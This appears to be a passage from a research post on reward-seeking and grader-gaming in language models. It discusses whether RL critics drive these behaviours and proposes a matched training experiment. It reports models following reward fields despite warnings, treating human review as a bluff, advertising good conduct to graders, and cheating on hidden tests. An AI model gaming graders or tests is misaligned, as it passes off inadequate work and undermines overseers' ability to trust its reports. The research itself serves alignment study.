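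*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test. The prompt asks for an odd or even number, but a "reward" field favours the opposite. The late checkpoint followed the field more often than the early one did. It also followed the field when it was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss". A model that obeyed any extra field would have followed it under all these names, so this one was responding to what the words mean. It sometimes followed the field even after the prompt called this misaligned, or warned that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

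Researchers disagree about what this implies. One commenter thinks such crude cheating suggests that the model cares about its score on the current task, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid revealing that goal. One reply is that the model had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences if it was caught. It might also have expected its developers to do little about such a small offence. A model might therefore pursue reward either for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and the test doesn't distinguish between these motives.

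A model can also take the grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short verbal descriptions. In coding tasks, the tool often detected awareness of a grader when the model's text gave no sign of it, and such cases became more common during training. The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic checked them with simpler probes, which broadly agreed.

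Researchers then weakened the activity associated with graders while the model worked. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. This is causal evidence that information about graders affected what the model did. The effects were mostly on presentation, and the experiment used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released.

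Information about a grader is also different from an estimate of value. A student may know that an examiner likes neat handwriting but have no idea what mark to expect.

### Learning about reward from text

The document experiments show that a language model can pursue reward using information that didn't come from a critic. The copies learned the documents by predicting the next word, and no reward depended on what the documents described. Even if OpenAI had used a critic to train o3, that critic could not have learned the grader's invented preferences. The model had to combine what it had read with an existing tendency to do what graders reward. The rats that approached the salt lever likewise responded to a change before they had any new experience of reward.

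A language model can also predict its own reward in words. When the o3 checkpoint concluded that the grader would fail an honest answer, it was predicting its reward, as a critic does. Unlike a PPO critic's estimate, the written prediction becomes part of the text the model continues, so it can affect every word that follows. AlphaZero's value estimate similarly affects each move.

Training can strengthen such reasoning without a critic. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a coding problem, and in four of them it reasons about what the hidden tests probably check. Three of those four pass, compared with one of the other four. Half of the eight answers pass, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets -1. The advantages of the four answers with this reasoning average (3 - 1)/4 = +0.5, and those of the others average -0.5. The update therefore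 makes reasoning about the tests more probable. At first this reasoning might just help the model write better code, but it becomes a problem when code can pass the tests without doing what the user wants.

Some models already reason about graders when reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding attempts at the start of that stage, and the rate stayed roughly the same afterwards. The habit must have come from earlier training, possibly from ordinary text about tests and AI training or from text written by other models, which Anthropic also used.

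Reasoning about a grader didn't usually lead to successful cheating. In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts.

### Was there a critic?

OpenAI's post and the main text by Højmark and colleagues don't name the algorithm used to train o3, so they don't show whether its training used a critic. Anthropic's description of how it trained Mythos 5.1 doesn't name one either. Redwood used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but that term means that a program checks the answers, and it applies to both PPO and GRPO.

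The model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please the grader is more informative. They told gpt-oss-120b to act for the grader, kept the attempts in which it did so, and removed the instruction from its reasoning. They then trained the model to imitate those attempts, without a reward or a critic. On the list-comprehension test, the original model favoured the grader over users by 29 points. Imitation raised the gap to 81 points, almost as high as the 83 that Redwood's reinforcement learning produced.

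So a model can become much more responsive to a grader even when that stage of training doesn't use a critic. The researchers chose examples that showed this preference, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning without a critic would produce it by itself. OpenAI may also have used a critic when it first trained gpt-oss-120b.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained matched models with and without a critic, or with shared and separate networks, and then tested them for reward-seeking. If someone has published such an experiment, it is hard to find. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) compares PPO with GRPO in classical reinforcement learning environments, but it measures performance rather than reward-seeking. The two methods also commonly use different discount factors, 0.99 for PPO and 1 for GRPO, so the critic isn't the only difference between them.

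Studies of a single model can't show whether training with a critic contributed to its behavior. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Developers used a critic in some of GLM-5.2's training. Even if GLM-5.3 also had one, researchers would need to compare it with a version trained without a critic.

A useful experiment would start from one language model and train four versions on the same tasks and rewards.

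| Version | What the critic could change |
|---|---|
| Group average, no critic | Nothing |
| Separate critic, $\lambda = 1$ | The amount of noise in the updates |
| Separate critic, $\lambda$ below 1 | The policy's updates, through errors in the critic's estimates |
| Shared trunk, $\lambda$ below 1 | The policy's own weights as well |

If only the last version became more responsive to the grader, shared weights would be the likely cause. If both versions with $\lambda$ below 1 did, the critic's errors would be a better explanation. Researchers should compare the versions at the same reward, not after the same number of updates, because responsiveness to the grader grew during o3's training and a method that learned faster could otherwise look more reward-seeking.

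Each version would also need several training runs, since results could vary by chance between runs. The document method seems fairly consistent. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times with different selections of documents, the rates of list comprehensions stayed within six percentage points of each other, although the selections overlapped heavily.

Getting a small model to seek reward at all may be harder. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the researchers could not produce much hacking in any reinforcement learning run that was feasible for them to study. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts at the task that had bugs but passed weak tests. The researchers switched to training models on examples of exploits, which involves no reward for a critic to predict.
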